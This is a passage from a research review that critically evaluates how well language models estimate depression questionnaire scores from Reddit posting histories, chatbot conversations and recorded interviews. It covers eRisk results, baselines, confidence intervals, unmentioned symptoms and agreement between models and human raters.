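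The prompt may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues used the step-by-step version of the method without its original Claude model, which was no longer available. In Ravenda and colleagues' tests on the 2020 data, Claude placed 47.14% of people in the right band when it answered directly, and 32.86% or 42.86%, depending on the encoder, when it reasoned step by step first. Another likely cause is that a careful model scores a symptom 0 when the posts do not mention it.

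Adaptive retrieval with Gemma-3-27B placed 51.90% of the people in the right band, so the low scores are not inherent in the retrieval method or the 2021 data. The contrast shows that a method's weak result can come from how high or low a model scores overall. It does not prove that Gemma is the better scorer, because the two sets of runs may differ in more than the model. Researchers could correct much of such an error by adding a fixed amount, estimated from earlier questionnaires, to every total, without improving the reading of any single post.

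### Results on the 2019 and 2020 data

Ravenda and colleagues used the 20 people from 2019 to compare up to 120 combinations of six language models, two prompts and ten encoders. The best result on each measure was 41.90% for exact agreement, 74.12% for closeness, 86.27% for total-score closeness and 55% for category agreement. These are the best of many results on a small group, so they are probably partly due to chance.

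The 2020 data are a fairer test because Ravenda and colleagues carried over five of the combinations they had already chosen. Category agreement fell for all five, and for two of them it dropped from 55% to 41.43%. Total-score closeness also fell for all five, by between 0.6 and 2.4 points, but exact agreement rose for three. An average of three combinations had the highest category agreement, placing 52.86% of the 70 people in the correct category, with an exact agreement of 39.52% and a total-score closeness of 74.10%.

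Selecting posts helped in these tests. On the 2019 data, GPT-4o-mini's category agreement was 55% when Ravenda and colleagues used retrieval to select posts, and 35% when they gave it as much of each history as would fit. For Claude on the 2020 data, the figures were 47.1% and 31.4%.

The highest exact agreement on the 2020 data is 43.13%, from UMer with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An older system trained on completed questionnaires and hand-labelled sentences reached 35.44%, but it placed 50% of people in the right severity band, compared with 36.23% for UMer. The newest runs use Gemma-3-27B and score lower than UMer with Gemini. Among the methods compared on Gemma, SREE had the highest exact agreement, at 36.33% on the 2020 data and 35.71% on the 2019 data. It placed 34.29% of people in the right band in 2020 and 20% in 2019.

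Giving the same answer to every question would be hard to beat here too. Wang and colleagues report that about 35% of the answers in the two earlier groups were 0 and about 32% were 1, so always answering 0 would score about 35% on exact agreement. Given the average totals of the two groups, always answering 1 would score roughly 73.5% on closeness, almost the same as the best 2020 figures of between 73 and 74%. The newer systems beat always answering 0 by several points on exact agreement, which is better evidence that they learn something from the posts.

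### Different bands and missing people

Category agreement also depends on whether researchers use eRisk's severity bands or those in the BDI-II manual. If a person's total is 12 and the system's is 8, the totals fall in different eRisk bands, but both are minimal under the manual's.

Ravenda and colleagues scored the same answers with both sets of bands. For Claude with step-by-step reasoning on the 2020 data, switching to the manual's bands raised category agreement from 32.86% (23 people) to 50% (35 people). With a different encoder, agreement rose from 42.86% to 54.29%. For GPT-4o-mini, the number of matches rose by only one, and one result on the 2019 data fell from 50% to 45%. The choice of bands can therefore matter more than the choice of system, and no fixed correction can convert results from one set of bands to the other.

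This affects the comparison between UMer and older systems, because Xu and colleagues state the manual's bands while the older results in their comparison use eRisk's. The other three measures do not depend on the bands, and on those UMer has little or no advantage over earlier work in 2021.

UMer's results also seem to leave some people out. With 80 people, each person counts for 1.25 percentage points, so neither a single run nor an average of three runs could produce a category agreement of 52.11%. That figure fits 37 out of 71 people. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 fit 34 out of 71 and 31 out of 69. The adaptive-retrieval figures in the same comparison all fit 80 people.

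Category agreement for UMer with Gemini would be 46.25% if it had been wrong about all nine missing people, and 57.5% if it had been right about all of them. It would still lead adaptive retrieval in either case, but its lead over CYUT, which scored 41.25%, could shrink to four people, even before allowing for the bands. The November runs use the same 79 people for every method and leave out only one person, whose complete answers were unavailable.

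### How much could be chance

For a share p of n people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Applied to the best category results in Ravenda and colleagues' tests and in Wang and colleagues', it gives:

| Data | Correct | Category agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 33% to 77% |
| 2020 | 37 of 70 | 52.9% | 41% to 65% |
| 2021 | 42 of 80 | 52.5% | 42% to 63% |

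The 2019 interval is so wide that the data can hardly distinguish a useful system from one that calls everybody severe, which would score 40%. The 2021 interval excludes the all-1 baseline's 33.75% but just includes the 42.5% for calling everybody severe. The intervals also don't account for the researchers picking the best of several runs. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, eRisk would need about 385 people, more than twice as many as in all three years together.

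Because both systems are scored on the same people, they should be compared by how often exactly one of them is right, rather than by whether their intervals overlap. Wang and colleagues' best run placed 42 people correctly and CYUT's placed 33. If Wang and colleagues' system was right about all of CYUT's 33 and nine more, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. But if it was right about 20 people whom CYUT got wrong, and wrong about 11 whom CYUT got right, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Published averages cannot show which of these happened, so researchers would need to release results for each person.

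Exact agreement is measured on more data, because 80 people give 1,680 answers. But a model's scores for the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so they do not count as 1,680 independent tests. If the share of exact matches varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for 80 people is about 3.3 points either way. Wang and colleagues' lead of 5.3 points over always answering 1 is larger than that. UMer's lead with Gemini is 0.6 points, or about ten answers.

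## Symptoms that the text does not mention

A person can post on Reddit for years without writing about sex, appetite or crying. The BDI-II has an item on each of these, and the eRisk task requires an answer to all 21 items. A system therefore needs a rule for items that the person's posts don't mention.

A post such as "I've slept well every night this month" is evidence that the symptom is absent, so it supports a 0 on the sleep item. A history with no posts about sleep gives no evidence for or against any of the four scores. According to *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, earlier methods entered 0 when they found nothing. On the completed form, that 0 looks the same as one based on a post. A reader who sees a 0 on the suicidal thoughts item would conclude that the person has no such thoughts, when the system may only have failed to find a post about them.

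### How people answered the items they had not written about

The main version of SREE, the phrase-extraction system, leaves an item unscored when it finds no phrase for it, so we can check how good a guess 0 is. The table counts person-item pairs, and its last two rows are calculated from the published scores.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 420 | 1,470 | 1,659 |
| Pairs with usable evidence | 327 (78%) | 946 (64%) | 1,064 (64%) |
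| Exact agreement on pairs with evidence | 36.1% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Exact agreement on all pairs, entering 0 for the rest | 35.7% | 36.3% | 30.7% |
| Total-score closeness on pairs with evidence | 78.4% | 81.2% | 83.3% |
| Total-score closeness on all pairs, entering 0 for the rest | 76.6% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| People's average answer on pairs without evidence | 1.13 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| People's average answer on all pairs | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.35 |

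When a system enters 0, its error equals the person's own answer. In 2021, SREE's closeness scores imply total errors of about 1,723 points over all pairs and 932 over the pairs with evidence. The other 791 points come from the 595 pairs without evidence, so the average answer for those pairs is about 1.33. This average is approximate because the published closeness for pairs with evidence is averaged over people who have different numbers of them. An error of one percentage point in that closeness figure would change the average answer by about 0.05.

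People therefore scored the symptoms they seemed not to have written about almost as high as the rest. By a similar calculation, about 21% of their answers on these items in 2021 were 0, compared with 23% of all answers. In these data, not mentioning a symptom was hardly any evidence that the person didn't have it.

Entering 0 for unmentioned items lowered the average person's total by about 10 points in 2021, roughly the width of a severity band. This largely explains why SREE placed only 20% of people in the right band that year. In 2020, when symptoms were milder, people answered 0 on about 40% of the unmentioned items. That year, the automatic zeros were right more often than the scores the model chose after reading evidence.

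Retrieving a fixed number of posts usually gives the model some text, even if none of it is relevant. On the pairs for which SREE found nothing, this method matched about 34% of answers in 2021, compared with 21% for entering 0. In 2020, it matched about 28%, compared with 40% for entering 0. Whether 0 is the better guess therefore depends mainly on how severe the group's symptoms are.

Some of these pairs did have evidence in the text, but SREE's extraction step missed it, as it does for many symptoms that annotators can see. The amount of evidence it keeps also depends on the minimum confidence setting. Raising that from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the posts kept from 86 to 26 per person. "No evidence" here therefore means that this model accepted none at the threshold used.

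Missing text explains only part of the errors. Even on pairs with evidence, SREE matched just over a third of the answers. For comparison, answering 1 to every question matches 32% of all pairs in 2021, with or without evidence. On these pairs with evidence, SREE beat the best competing method by 3.0 points in 2019, 0.4 points (about four answers) in 2020 and 2.0 points in 2021.

### Which symptoms people write about

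In *On the incidence of depression symptoms on social media*, Ríssola, Aragón and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how visible each questionnaire item is in people's posts. They used about 90,000 Reddit posts by 214 people and 1.1 million tweets by 522 people, all of whom had written that they had a diagnosis of depression. They turned each item's title and answer options into a search query, then averaged the relevance scores of the top 1,000 posts. Indecisiveness and changes in sleep were consistently among the most visible items. Sadness, punishment feelings and irritability were among the least visible.

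The search method probably explains much of this result, since it would be odd if people with depression seldom wrote about being sad. One of the two methods adds a weight for each query word in a post, so a long query can score higher than a short one. The queries for sleep and indecisiveness had 17 and 14 words, while those for sadness, punishment feelings and irritability had seven, six and five. When Ríssola and colleagues had ChatGPT write new queries for six items, punishment feelings and irritability moved up, and indecisiveness and sleep moved down. They caution that a low score means standard searches do not easily find the evidence, which may still exist.

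Human judgements give a different order. For the DepreSym collection, Pérez and colleagues had three assessors read about 1,000 sentences per item, taken from the top results of 37 search runs. The table shows, for some of the items, how many sentences all three accepted as evidence.

| Item | Sentences accepted by all three |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 260 |
| Crying | 230 |
| Changes in sleep | 203 |
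| Sadness | 179 |
| Loss of interest in sex | 97 |
| Indecisiveness | 61 |
| Punishment feelings | 21 |

Sleep ranks near the top and punishment feelings near the bottom in both studies, but indecisiveness ranks differently in each. Many posts contain words such as "decisions" and "difficult", but few show that the writer has trouble deciding. In Ríssola and colleagues' data, indecisiveness and sleep also scored high among users without a known diagnosis, so posting about a topic is weak evidence of having the symptom.

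Other studies also find that some symptoms are more visible in text than others. Aragón, López-Monroy and colleagues (2025) found in *Online expressions, offline struggles* that suicidal thoughts, crying, self-dislike and sleep changes were especially common among users with depression, while other users mostly expressed sadness or pessimism. *Automatic Depressive Symptom Detection on Social Media Using the BDI-II* (2026) reports that systems detect emotional symptoms more reliably, and that cognitively complex, behavioural and sensitive symptoms are underrepresented in posts. Tăbușcă, Uban and Dinu (2026) also studied symptom visibility, and *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* cites their work as evidence that it differs substantially between questionnaire items.

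The systems entered in eRisk 2020 tended to score more visible items less accurately. Across the 21 items, Ríssola and colleagues found a correlation of −0.51 between visibility and the systems' average exact agreement. They think this is because items with more matching posts also bring in more irrelevant ones. People may also rarely write about symptoms that few of them have, in which case a low guess would often be right for the less visible items. Query length could also contribute, since longer queries went with lower accuracy.

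### Why repetition looks like severity

If leaving a symptom out of the text hardly lowers the person's expected answer, mentioning it often may not raise that answer much either. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* reports practically no correlation (between 0.02 and 0.03) between the number of phrases SREE extracted for an item and the person's own answer. But when the model received all the phrases, their number correlated at about 0.5 with the score it gave.

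How often someone mentions a symptom depends on how much they post, over what period and in which forums. One person might complain of tiredness 30 times in three years but be only slightly more tired than usual, while another might write once that they can't get out of bed. A model that reads all 30 complaints together tends to treat them as a sign of severity. SREE's scoring prompt may add to this tendency because it calls for repeated support.

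Passing on only a few representative phrases reduced the problem. It raised exact agreement by 7.2 points in 2019, 3.5 in 2020 and 1.9 in 2021, before SREE's check for absent symptoms was applied. Systems that pass on 20 or more posts per item could have the same weakness. But the near-zero correlation was measured across different people and items, so a sudden increase in one person's complaints could still be informative.

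### Other people, quotations and jokes

A post can contain words that match a symptom without being evidence about its author. Adaptive retrieval selected 2,239 posts without labelled evidence from the 20 histories of 2019, including advice and good wishes to other people. SREE's extraction step rejected 1,663 of them, but it also made mistakes. It took "Punished for our sins", from a general discussion of theology, as a sign that the user felt punished. In a thread about tax, it took a user's remark about not knowing what they were talking about as a sign of worthlessness.

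SREE's later check is supposed to catch such cases. It raised exact agreement by 1.7 points in 2019 and 1.0 in 2021, but lowered it by 0.7 in 2020. One reason for the small effect may be that the check again treats a symptom the text does not mention as absent. If the only phrase SREE found for fatigue is about the user's sister, a verdict of "absent" gives the item a score of 0. But the sister's exhaustion is no evidence about the user's, so to be consistent, SREE should leave the item unscored.

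Jokes are harder to interpret, because the same sentence can be an exaggeration or a disguised admission, depending on who writes it. SREE's instructions exclude metaphor and rhetoric that contain no literal self-report. UMer, which first writes a profile of the user, can instead treat a person's humour as a way of hiding distress. Either approach will be wrong for some people, and a single post seldom shows which one applies.

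### Old posts and a two-week questionnaire

Much of a posting history can be far older than the two weeks that the standard BDI-II covers. If an average 2019 history of 521 posts covered two years, about ten of those posts would fall in the last two weeks. SREE's extraction step kept 86 posts per person from the whole history, so at that rate it would keep only one or two of the ten.

One or two posts can't cover the questionnaire's 21 items. In *ReDSM5* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts that an expert labelled for the symptoms of major depression, the average post expressed 1.39 symptoms. A system that used only posts from the two-week period would therefore leave most of the form empty. Using the person's whole history fills more of it, but partly with evidence about how they used to feel.

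SREE uses a user's whole posting history, and its prompts contain no instruction about when the user wrote each post. In one of its examples, a user has had depression since middle school and says that life can feel hopeless on some days. SREE treats this as evidence of sadness and pessimism. The post shows a long-standing problem but gives little indication of how the user has felt in the last two weeks.

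Old posts can show what was normal for the person, which is useful for the BDI-II items that ask about change. To use them this way, a system would have to give the model the posts' dates and ask it to separate the person's past from their present state.

### How far annotators and models agree on what counts as evidence

In DepreSym, a sentence counts as evidence of a symptom if it is on topic and gives information about the writer's own state. For loss of energy, "Even brushing my teeth is too exhausting for me right now" counts, but a general statement that low electrolytes can make people feel low on energy does not.

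Pérez and colleagues' assessors were a psychologist, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, the last two from computer science. The study measures agreement between two assessors with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of sentences on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters because most sentences are irrelevant. Two people who each accepted 11% of the sentences at random would still agree on about 80% of them, and their kappa would be 0.

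On the first three symptoms, the median kappa was 0.38. It rose to 0.55 after the assessors discussed the unclear cases and judged the same sentences again, without the option of answering "undecided". Over all 21 symptoms, the median was 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for all three assessors, was 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require. The definition of the symptom also matters. The expert who labelled *ReDSM5* found no symptom of major depression in 392 posts that had come up as relevant to the BDI-II.

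The models in the same study accepted too many sentences as evidence. GPT-4 accepted 93% of the sentences that all three assessors had accepted. But it accepted 7,051 sentences in total, and at least two assessors agreed with it on only 56% of those, compared with 36% for ChatGPT. GPT-4's rejections were much more reliable, since at least two assessors agreed with 96% of them. Its kappa with individual assessors was between 0.52 and 0.54, not far below the assessors' agreement with each other.

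These models date from 2023, but small recent models have similar trouble. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had to judge whether a sentence was first-person evidence of a given symptom. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted sentences that are right with the share of relevant sentences found.

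Gemma 3 4B had an F1 of 0.267 when the prompt gave only a definition of each symptom, and 0.171 when it also included up to 30 labelled examples. With the examples, the model found 101 of the 122 labelled symptoms but produced 1,708 false alarms, up from 421 with definitions alone.

Bao and colleagues raised F1 to 0.389, the best result in the study, by having a larger model turn the examples into a short written guideline for each symptom. The guideline lists what counts as evidence, what does not, typical vocabulary and borderline cases. The larger model's ability may account for some of the gain.

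The guidelines worked much better for some symptoms than for others. F1 was 0.71 for crying, which has distinctive vocabulary, and 0 for loss of energy, which shares vocabulary with tiredness. These figures are rough because the test had only about six positive examples per symptom. On depression posts from another collection, PsySym, the same model and guidelines reached 0.71 for loss of energy. Across all symptoms in that collection, the guidelines raised the average only from 0.594 with definitions alone to 0.598.

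### Ambiguous hints from someone who seems depressed

Some posts are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "I stayed in again this weekend" could indicate a loss of interest, a lack of money or a wish to read. When a model scores a questionnaire, such a post usually appears among others about low mood, which could influence how the model interprets it.

In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to explain 604 social episodes in which someone's behaviour had several plausible explanations. When the narrator also described symptoms of low mood, taken from the PHQ-9, the share of negative explanations for the same episodes rose from 30.5% to 38.9%. Among interpretations that concerned the narrator, the positive share rose slightly, from 18.2% to 20.7%. When the narrator kept asking about the same episode, the models became more certain without receiving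 any new facts.

If the same thing happens in questionnaire scoring, a model could give a vague remark a higher score when the rest of the history is gloomy. That would sometimes be reasonable, because depressive symptoms tend to occur together. But one clear symptom could then raise the scores for several others, making the 21 scores less independent than they appear. Fong and colleagues studied explanations of events, however, not symptom scores. The favourable view of the narrator could also lower the scores for items such as worthlessness and self-dislike. And most of the models Xu and colleagues tested on eRisk data tended to score too low, so any upward bias was not the main source of their errors.

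### Leaving items unscored

If a model leaves an item blank when the text doesn't provide an answer, it avoids giving a false 0. This matters most for suicidal thoughts and symptoms that people tend to keep private, because a mistaken 0 could reassure a reader who ought to ask about them. Blank items also show how much of the form is based on the text. If a model scores only 13 of 21 items, the reader has a better idea of what it found than if it fills in all 21.

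Abstaining on some items leaves the total incomplete. In 2020 and 2021, SREE left an average of seven or eight items per person unscored. Suppose a system scores 14 items and they add up to 17. The seven missing items could add 0 to 21 points, so the full total could be anywhere from 17 to 38. That range runs from mild to severe in both the manual's bands and eRisk's. Neither set of bands applies to a total from 14 items, so *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* reports no category agreement for the version of SREE that abstains.

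A system could scale the total up in proportion, which gives 17 × 21/14 = 25.5 here. This assumes that the missing answers resemble the others. In the eRisk data they roughly did, so scaling would probably have been more accurate on average than entering 0. But scaling also multiplies any error in the 14 scores, and the scaled total would still have no validated severity bands.

Abstention can also make a system look better than it is. A system that answers only the easiest items will have high exact agreement but be of little use, so accuracy should be reported with coverage. SREE's comparison is fair in this respect because it uses the same pairs for every method, but SREE's own extraction step chose those pairs, which may favour SREE.

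*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* suggests that clinicians could ask patients directly about the unresolved items. That would work, but a patient willing to answer seven or eight questions would probably answer all 21. Abstaining is more useful when nobody can ask the patient. The system can then report the symptoms it found evidence for and mark the rest as unknown, without giving a total or a severity band.

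## Scoring from written answers, chats and clinical interviews

Reddit users leave many symptoms unmentioned partly because nobody has asked about them. When people are asked, in writing, in a chat or in an interview, a model's scores generally follow their own questionnaire answers or a clinician's ratings more closely. It is hard to say how much more closely, because these studies differ from the eRisk work in their questionnaires, groups of people and statistics.

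### Correlation and agreement

Many of the studies report a correlation between two sets of scores. Pearson's r is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. Either correlation can be high even when the errors are large.

Suppose five people fill in the PHQ-9, and a model that reads their texts always scores them 6 points too high:

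| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own total | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Model's total | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |

Both correlations are a perfect 1. Yet every total is wrong, and at the usual cut-off of 10 the model flags B and C by mistake. Other statistics detect the problem:

- The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error in points, here 6.
- Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared penalties, it is 1 − D/Dₑ, where D is the average squared difference between each person's two scores and Dₑ is the average over all possible pairings of the two sets. Here it is 1 − 36/72 = 0.50. The concordance correlation coefficient, which some interview studies report, is the same quantity.
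- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between people. Here the variance between people is 22.5 and the variance between the two sources of scores is 18, so the ICC is 22.5/40.5 = 0.56. A second version of the ICC ignores constant shifts and would give 1, so a paper has to state which one it used.

As with the eRisk measures, an MAE means little without the error of a constant answer to compare it with.

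### Written answers to open questions

In *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, Onysk and Huys (2025) asked 422 people recruited through Prolific to describe their state in their own words. The questions went from one on overall wellbeing, to three on broader topics, to eight that matched the PHQ-9 items other than suicidal thoughts. People had 90 seconds for each answer and had to write at least 30 words. They then filled in the PHQ-9 themselves, so the criterion was self-report.

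Onysk and Huys gave a small open model, Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, one question and answer at a time and had it choose a response to the matching multiple-choice question. They averaged 50 responses per answer. These averages correlated with people's own choices at 0.52 to 0.84, depending on the question.

The scores were too high overall, and they varied most for people who had marked a symptom as "not at all" present. Onysk and Huys suggest that these people often didn't say outright that they were free of the symptom. Someone who writes 30 words about their sleep may also mention a minor complaint to fill the space, which could have pushed the scores up. Models that scored Reddit histories usually had the opposite problem and entered too many low scores.

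When the model received all eight answers together, most of this bias disappeared, and its totals correlated at 0.84 with people's own. None of the open questions covered suicidal thoughts, so the model must have inferred its scores for that item from the other symptoms. Those scores correlated at 0.55 with people's own answers. In a related test on held-out people, a simple regression on the other eight questionnaire scores predicted this item better than the model's internal representation of the written answers did (0.60 against 0.50).

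These correlations come from favourable conditions. People wrote about each symptom and then rated the same symptoms in the same session, so their text was close to a longer version of the questionnaire. The correlations Onysk and Huys report also do not show how many points the totals were off by.

### A questionnaire given as a chat

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned the BDI Fast Screen, a seven-item version of the BDI-II, into a conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot asked a fixed series of questions in Chinese and waited for a free-text reply to each. It then gave each item the score whose official wording best matched the replies.

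The 115 participants were adults who came to a psychological service in Zhengzhou. A psychiatrist had diagnosed 28 of them with depression, and this diagnosis was the main criterion. For safety reasons, Jin and colleagues did not invite 12 people with severe depression. They also excluded anyone whose main problem was another mental disorder.

The chat separated people with and without a depression diagnosis well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. This means a randomly chosen person with a diagnosis would score higher than a randomly chosen person without one about 95% of the time, counting ties as half. With a cut-off of 3 points, the chat flagged 25 of the 28 people with depression and 10 of the 87 without, for a kappa of 0.72 with the diagnosis. Jin and colleagues picked this cut-off because it worked best on the same people. The established cut-off of 4 would have flagged 22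 of the 28 with depression and 2 of the 87 without, which works out to a higher kappa of about 0.80.

The chat agreed much less well with self-report. Its totals had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the PHQ-9, and the two instruments' classifications had a kappa of 0.43. The PHQ-9 also agreed less well with the diagnosis than the chat did (kappa 0.55), but this is weak evidence that the chat is better, because the PHQ-9 performed unusually badly in this study. The diagnosed people averaged only 6.5 points on it, and a cut-off of 9 would have identified only seven of them.

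The 115 people did not fill in the ordinary BDI Fast Screen, so the study can't separate the effect of the chat from the effect of the questionnaire. Another 67 people took both versions, but Jin and colleagues used that group to compare satisfaction, which was slightly higher for the chat. The sample is also small. The chat found 25 of 28 cases, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The study included no one with severe depression or other disorders, so the results don't show how the chat would perform among everyone who comes to such a service.

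### Ordinary conversations with a mental-health chatbot

People who use a chatbot for support often talk about their mood and sleep without answering a questionnaire. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) argue that an automatic estimate of depression severity is most useful for this kind of text, since text from a formal assessment usually comes with a score already. The researchers work for Slingshot AI, and their data came from its chatbot, Ash.

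Tieleman and colleagues used the first week of conversation from 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before they started. Predictions were again compared with self-reported scores. The team adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, to output one number, the predicted total, instead of text, so it gives no item scores or written reasons.

Only 18% of the users had scored below 10, which left few training examples of mild or absent symptoms. To add more, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for users who had skipped the questionnaire, and kept the cases it rated as mild. They then added estimates from their own partly trained models, which brought the training set from 3,111 to 5,524 people.

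On 422 users held back for testing, the predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the PHQ-9 and an MAE of 3.98 points. The users' scores had a standard deviation of about 6.4, so predicting the average for everyone would have produced an error of roughly 5 points. Using the conversations reduced that error by about a quarter, a modest gain, but the correlation is well above the 0.29 to 0.39 that Tieleman and colleagues cite from earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages.

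The model's predictions tended towards the middle of the scale. It placed only one of the 29 people with minimal symptoms and 51 of the 127 with severe symptoms in the right band. It was right or off by one band for 88% of users, but putting everybody in the "moderately severe" band would have done the same for 80%.

The same problem affects screening. At the cut-off of 10, the model's sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity 0.64. About 91% of the people it flagged had reached the cut-off, but so had 80% of the whole group. If only one person in ten had reached it, fewer than one in four flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

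Some of the errors may come from the questionnaire. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare the transcripts with the PHQ-9 totals, and it found a direct contradiction in 10% of all cases and a third of cases in the minimal band. Some people may have rushed through the form to reach the chatbot. The questionnaire also covered the two weeks before the first conversation, while the text came from the week after, so a few people's symptoms may have changed.

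### Recorded interviews with self-reported scores

Many interview studies use DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 recorded interviews in which a human operator controls a virtual interviewer, Ellie. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and includes interviews by a fully automatic interviewer. Although researchers often call these recordings clinical interviews, the models' scores are compared with the PHQ-8 that participants filled in themselves. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts, and its scores run from 0 to 24.

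*SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that scores the eight items from the words, sound and video of an interview. The network first removes the interviewer's speech, which is a useful precaution because Burdisso and colleagues showed in 2024 that many earlier systems got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions, not from what the participants said (cited by Tieleman and colleagues).

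On the 56 test interviews, SIGMA's totals had a correlation of 0.78 with the participants' own, a concordance of 0.76 and an MAE of 3.30 points, the best results among the systems compared. Nearly all of the accuracy came from the transcript, which gave a concordance of 0.75 on its own, while sound alone or video alone gave one close to 0.

The totals were much more accurate than the individual answers. The share of people whose item score was predicted correctly ranged from 36% for tiredness to 65% for depressed mood. On tiredness, 30.5% of participants answered "not at all" and at least one other answer was more common, so the network was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

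SIGMA also scored people with few symptoms too high and people with many too low. For participants with totals from 10 to 19, its scores were on average more than 2 points too low. This matters at the cut-off of 10, where SIGMA's specificity was 0.90 but its sensitivity was only 0.59. When Tang and colleagues averaged the predictions from five training runs, the averaged scores missed 10 of the 21 people above the cut-off, including three with totals between 16 and 19.

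*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) used the same 56 interviews to test a system that produces written reasons as well as scores. A large open model, Qwen2.5-72B, links each question and answer to the relevant PHQ-8 items. The model then takes four "specialist" roles, each covering a group of related symptoms. A final stage checks the whole profile and can send scores back for revision once.

This procedure had an MAE of 3.96 points, compared with 4.54 when the same model scored the interview in one step. A statistical correction fitted to 219 other interviews reduced the MAE to 3.41 and raised the kappa for screening from 0.57 to 0.63. But the published figures imply that the corrected system found 13 of the 21 people above the cut-off, one fewer than before. Kappa rose because false alarms fell from four to one. In screening, missing one more person could matter more than avoiding three false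 alarms.

A more capable model doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Chen and Peng cite another study in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 classified 70 to 73% of the E-DAIC participants correctly. Labeling everyone in the test set as not depressed would be correct for 62.5% of them. That study may have used a different procedure, and because the test set has 56 people, each person counts for almost 2 percentage points.

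### Interviews scored by trained raters

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) compared models' depression scores with those of trained raters, using 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. In each interview, a research assistant asked about the ten MADRS symptoms and scored each from 0 to 6, for a maximum total of 60. Before starting, every assistant had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on separate practice ratings.

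Kebe and colleagues gave the transcripts to 25 open models. When a model scored each symptom from the relevant part of the interview and a program added up the scores, most models had a mean absolute error of about 3.7 to 4.4 points. Judging by the number of patients in each severity band, giving everyone a middling total of 20 would have been off by roughly 10 points on average. These models therefore removed more than half of that error, a much larger share than models could remove when scoring the chatbot conversations.

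Asking for the total directly raised the MAE from 3.80 to 5.53 for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 4.03 to 21.09 for QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length. Nearly 4 points of QwQ's error came from unusable replies, about 35 per run, each of which the researchers counted as the maximum error of 60 points. Reasoning models had no clear advantage when the prompt included detailed definitions and examples.

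Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points clinically acceptable. They borrowed this threshold from how much a patient's score has to change to matter. An average below 6 can still include patients whose totals are off by 10 or more. Only one person rated each session, so the study can't show how much of the error is disagreement that would also occur between two trained raters.

*The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) used interviews from drug trials, in which the clinician follows a script of set questions and follow-ups for each symptom. The researchers are from Clario, a company that supports such trials. Expert reviewers had listened to the recordings and given their own MADRS scores, which the researchers used as the standard for comparison.

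The best system was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Fodor and colleagues trained on 1,100 of the interviews. On 251 test interviews, its totals had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the reviewers' and an MAE of 2.96 points. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which used Kebe and colleagues' prompt without any training on these interviews, had correlations of about 0.85 and MAEs of 4.0 to 4.1 points.

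Correlation isn't enough to judge the scores for single symptoms either. GPT-4.1's scores correlated better than RoBERTa's with the reviewers' scores on most items, but RoBERTa's were closer in points, probably because it had learned how strictly these reviewers use the scale. For suicidal thoughts, RoBERTa did clearly better on both measures. Fodor and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-4.1 cautious on that subject.

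They also tested whether RoBERTa's scores could be used to detect faulty ratings by the interviewing clinicians. In test sets of 305 interviews, 30 of which had faulty ratings, a classifier that compared the clinicians' scores with the reviewers' found about 24 of the 30 and raised 12 false alarms. Using RoBERTa's scores instead of the reviewers', it found about eight and raised 36 false alarms. The comparison favours the reviewers, because they had labelled ratings as faulty partly by how far these differed from their own. Even so, RoBERTa's scores, which correlated at 0.87 with expert ratings, were of little use for finding clinicians' mistakes.

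In both studies, a trained person had already asked about every symptom and followed up on vague answers, so the models did only the scoring part of the clinician's work. The transcripts also leave out facial expression and tone of voice, which a rater can use to score items such as apparent sadness.

### Interviews with simulated patients

In the eRisk persona tasks, the systems have to conduct the interview themselves. The organisers built the twelve simulated patients for 2025 with GPT-4o (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*). Each persona's instructions contained a biography, a way of speaking, a preset BDI-II total and up to four key symptoms to display repeatedly. Three clinicians interviewed the draft personas and rated how realistic they were.

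The three clinicians read the writings of the real user behind each persona and agreed on a BDI-II total and a list of symptoms. The systems had to recover this judgement from a conversation, and were scored against it rather than against self-report or a diagnosis.

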